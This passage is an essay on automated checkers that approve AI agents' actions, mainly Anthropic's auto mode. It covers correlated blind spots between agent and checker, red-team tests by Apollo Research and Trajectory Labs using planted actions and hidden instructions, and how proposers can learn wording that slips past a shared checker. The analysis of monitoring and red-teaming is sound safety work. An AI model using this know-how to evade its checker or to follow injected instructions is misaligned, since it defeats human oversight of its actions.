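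However, only the actions that auto mode blocks count towards the limits. If auto mode fails to recognise a danger, it does not return the decision to the user, who may not know about the danger. A ministry or board that used an automated reader would have the same problem if it saw only the proposals the reader had questioned.

### Mistakes that the proposer and checker share

The main objection to automated checking is that the approver has to trust the checker, which may fail on the same proposals where the proposer failed. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 bad proposals, and 400 of them rest on a false belief that the checker shares. The checker passes all 400 and catches 95% of the other 600, for a detection rate of 57%. Running it a second time would raise this to 60% at most. Adding a much weaker reader who doesn't share the false belief, and who catches half of the 430 bad proposals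 the checker missed the first time, would raise it to about 79%.

Auto mode's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read, so a persuasive argument from the agent can't influence the check. This also means the check sometimes can't determine whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it. The check and the agent are both Claude models, and withholding explanations doesn't correct mistakes they learned in training.

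A human second reader is no guarantee either, because a reader with different weaknesses is useful only if they also pay attention. Anthropic's testers caught hardly any of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

Approvers who use the same checker are also likely to miss the same faults. Suppose 100 offices receive proposals with the same fault, and each office's reviewer has an independent 10% chance of missing it. About ten of the proposals will pass. If all the offices instead use one checker that has a 10% chance of being unable to detect that kind of fault, there is a 90% chance that none will pass and a 10% chance that all 100 will. The average is the same, but a hundred simultaneous failures may be much harder to repair than ten.

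Proposers can also learn what passes the shared checker. Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues advise companies to write their reports with AI readers in mind, for instance by plainly explaining anything unusual. Clearer reports help every reader, but a company could use the same methods to find wording that gets a bad pay plan a good rating from the software, and that wording would mislead every investor who used the software.

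### Testing the checker

Defenders of automated checking can reply that an automated checker is easier to test and correct than a person. A judge who discovers one planted warrant will look for the next, but an engineer can run thousands of planted cases through a checker without changing how it handles later ones. If it catches all 300 planted cases in a test, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar cases, though it may still miss other kinds of fault.

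Anthropic gave the research company Apollo Research two weeks to attack auto mode with planted actions. After Anthropic used the results to improve the check, the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Apollo had kept secret. On the secret set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. One advantage of a shared checker is that a correction like this reaches every user at once.

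In another evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material that the agent would read. All 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed. But even with the permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the perfect score shows little about what auto mode added.

A checker also doesn't tire, and it can free people for a few large decisions. They may not use the time this way, since some developers start more work instead. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck about running three or four agents at once, and about one that produced three pull requests overnight. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The extra pull requests still need review, so people may be overloaded by finished code instead of single commands.

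### What the approver still has to decide

Reading ordinary proposals that the checker has allowed is a slow way to learn how many bad ones it misses. Suppose one proposal in 100 is bad and the checker stops 89% of the bad ones. Only about one in 900 of the proposals it allows will be bad, so someone reading them at random would seldom find a mistake. To estimate the detection rate, the approver needs to plant bad proposals, including some based on the proposer's known errors. The approver should also find out how many good proposals the checker refuses. Where possible, someone other than the checker's maker should supply the tests, and the approver should repeat them when the proposer or the checker changes.

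The approver also has to know what evidence the checker receives. A system that reads only a proposal's text may judge whether the argument is consistent, but it can't discover that a supporting figure is false without looking it up.

Other questions depend on what the approver wants, and a more accurate checker can't answer them alone. Auto mode's mistakes about consent arose partly because users hadn't said exactly what the agent was allowed to do. An investor has to decide how much to care about profit, pay or pollution before using software to decide how to vote. If the investor just gives the software ISS's guidelines, its voting recommendations will follow ISS's priorities.

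The approver has to choose which decisions to make personally. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Engineers at Nuro and Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that they keep control of messages to other people. Gusto's engineer, who says "you're still responsible for what happens", weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be.
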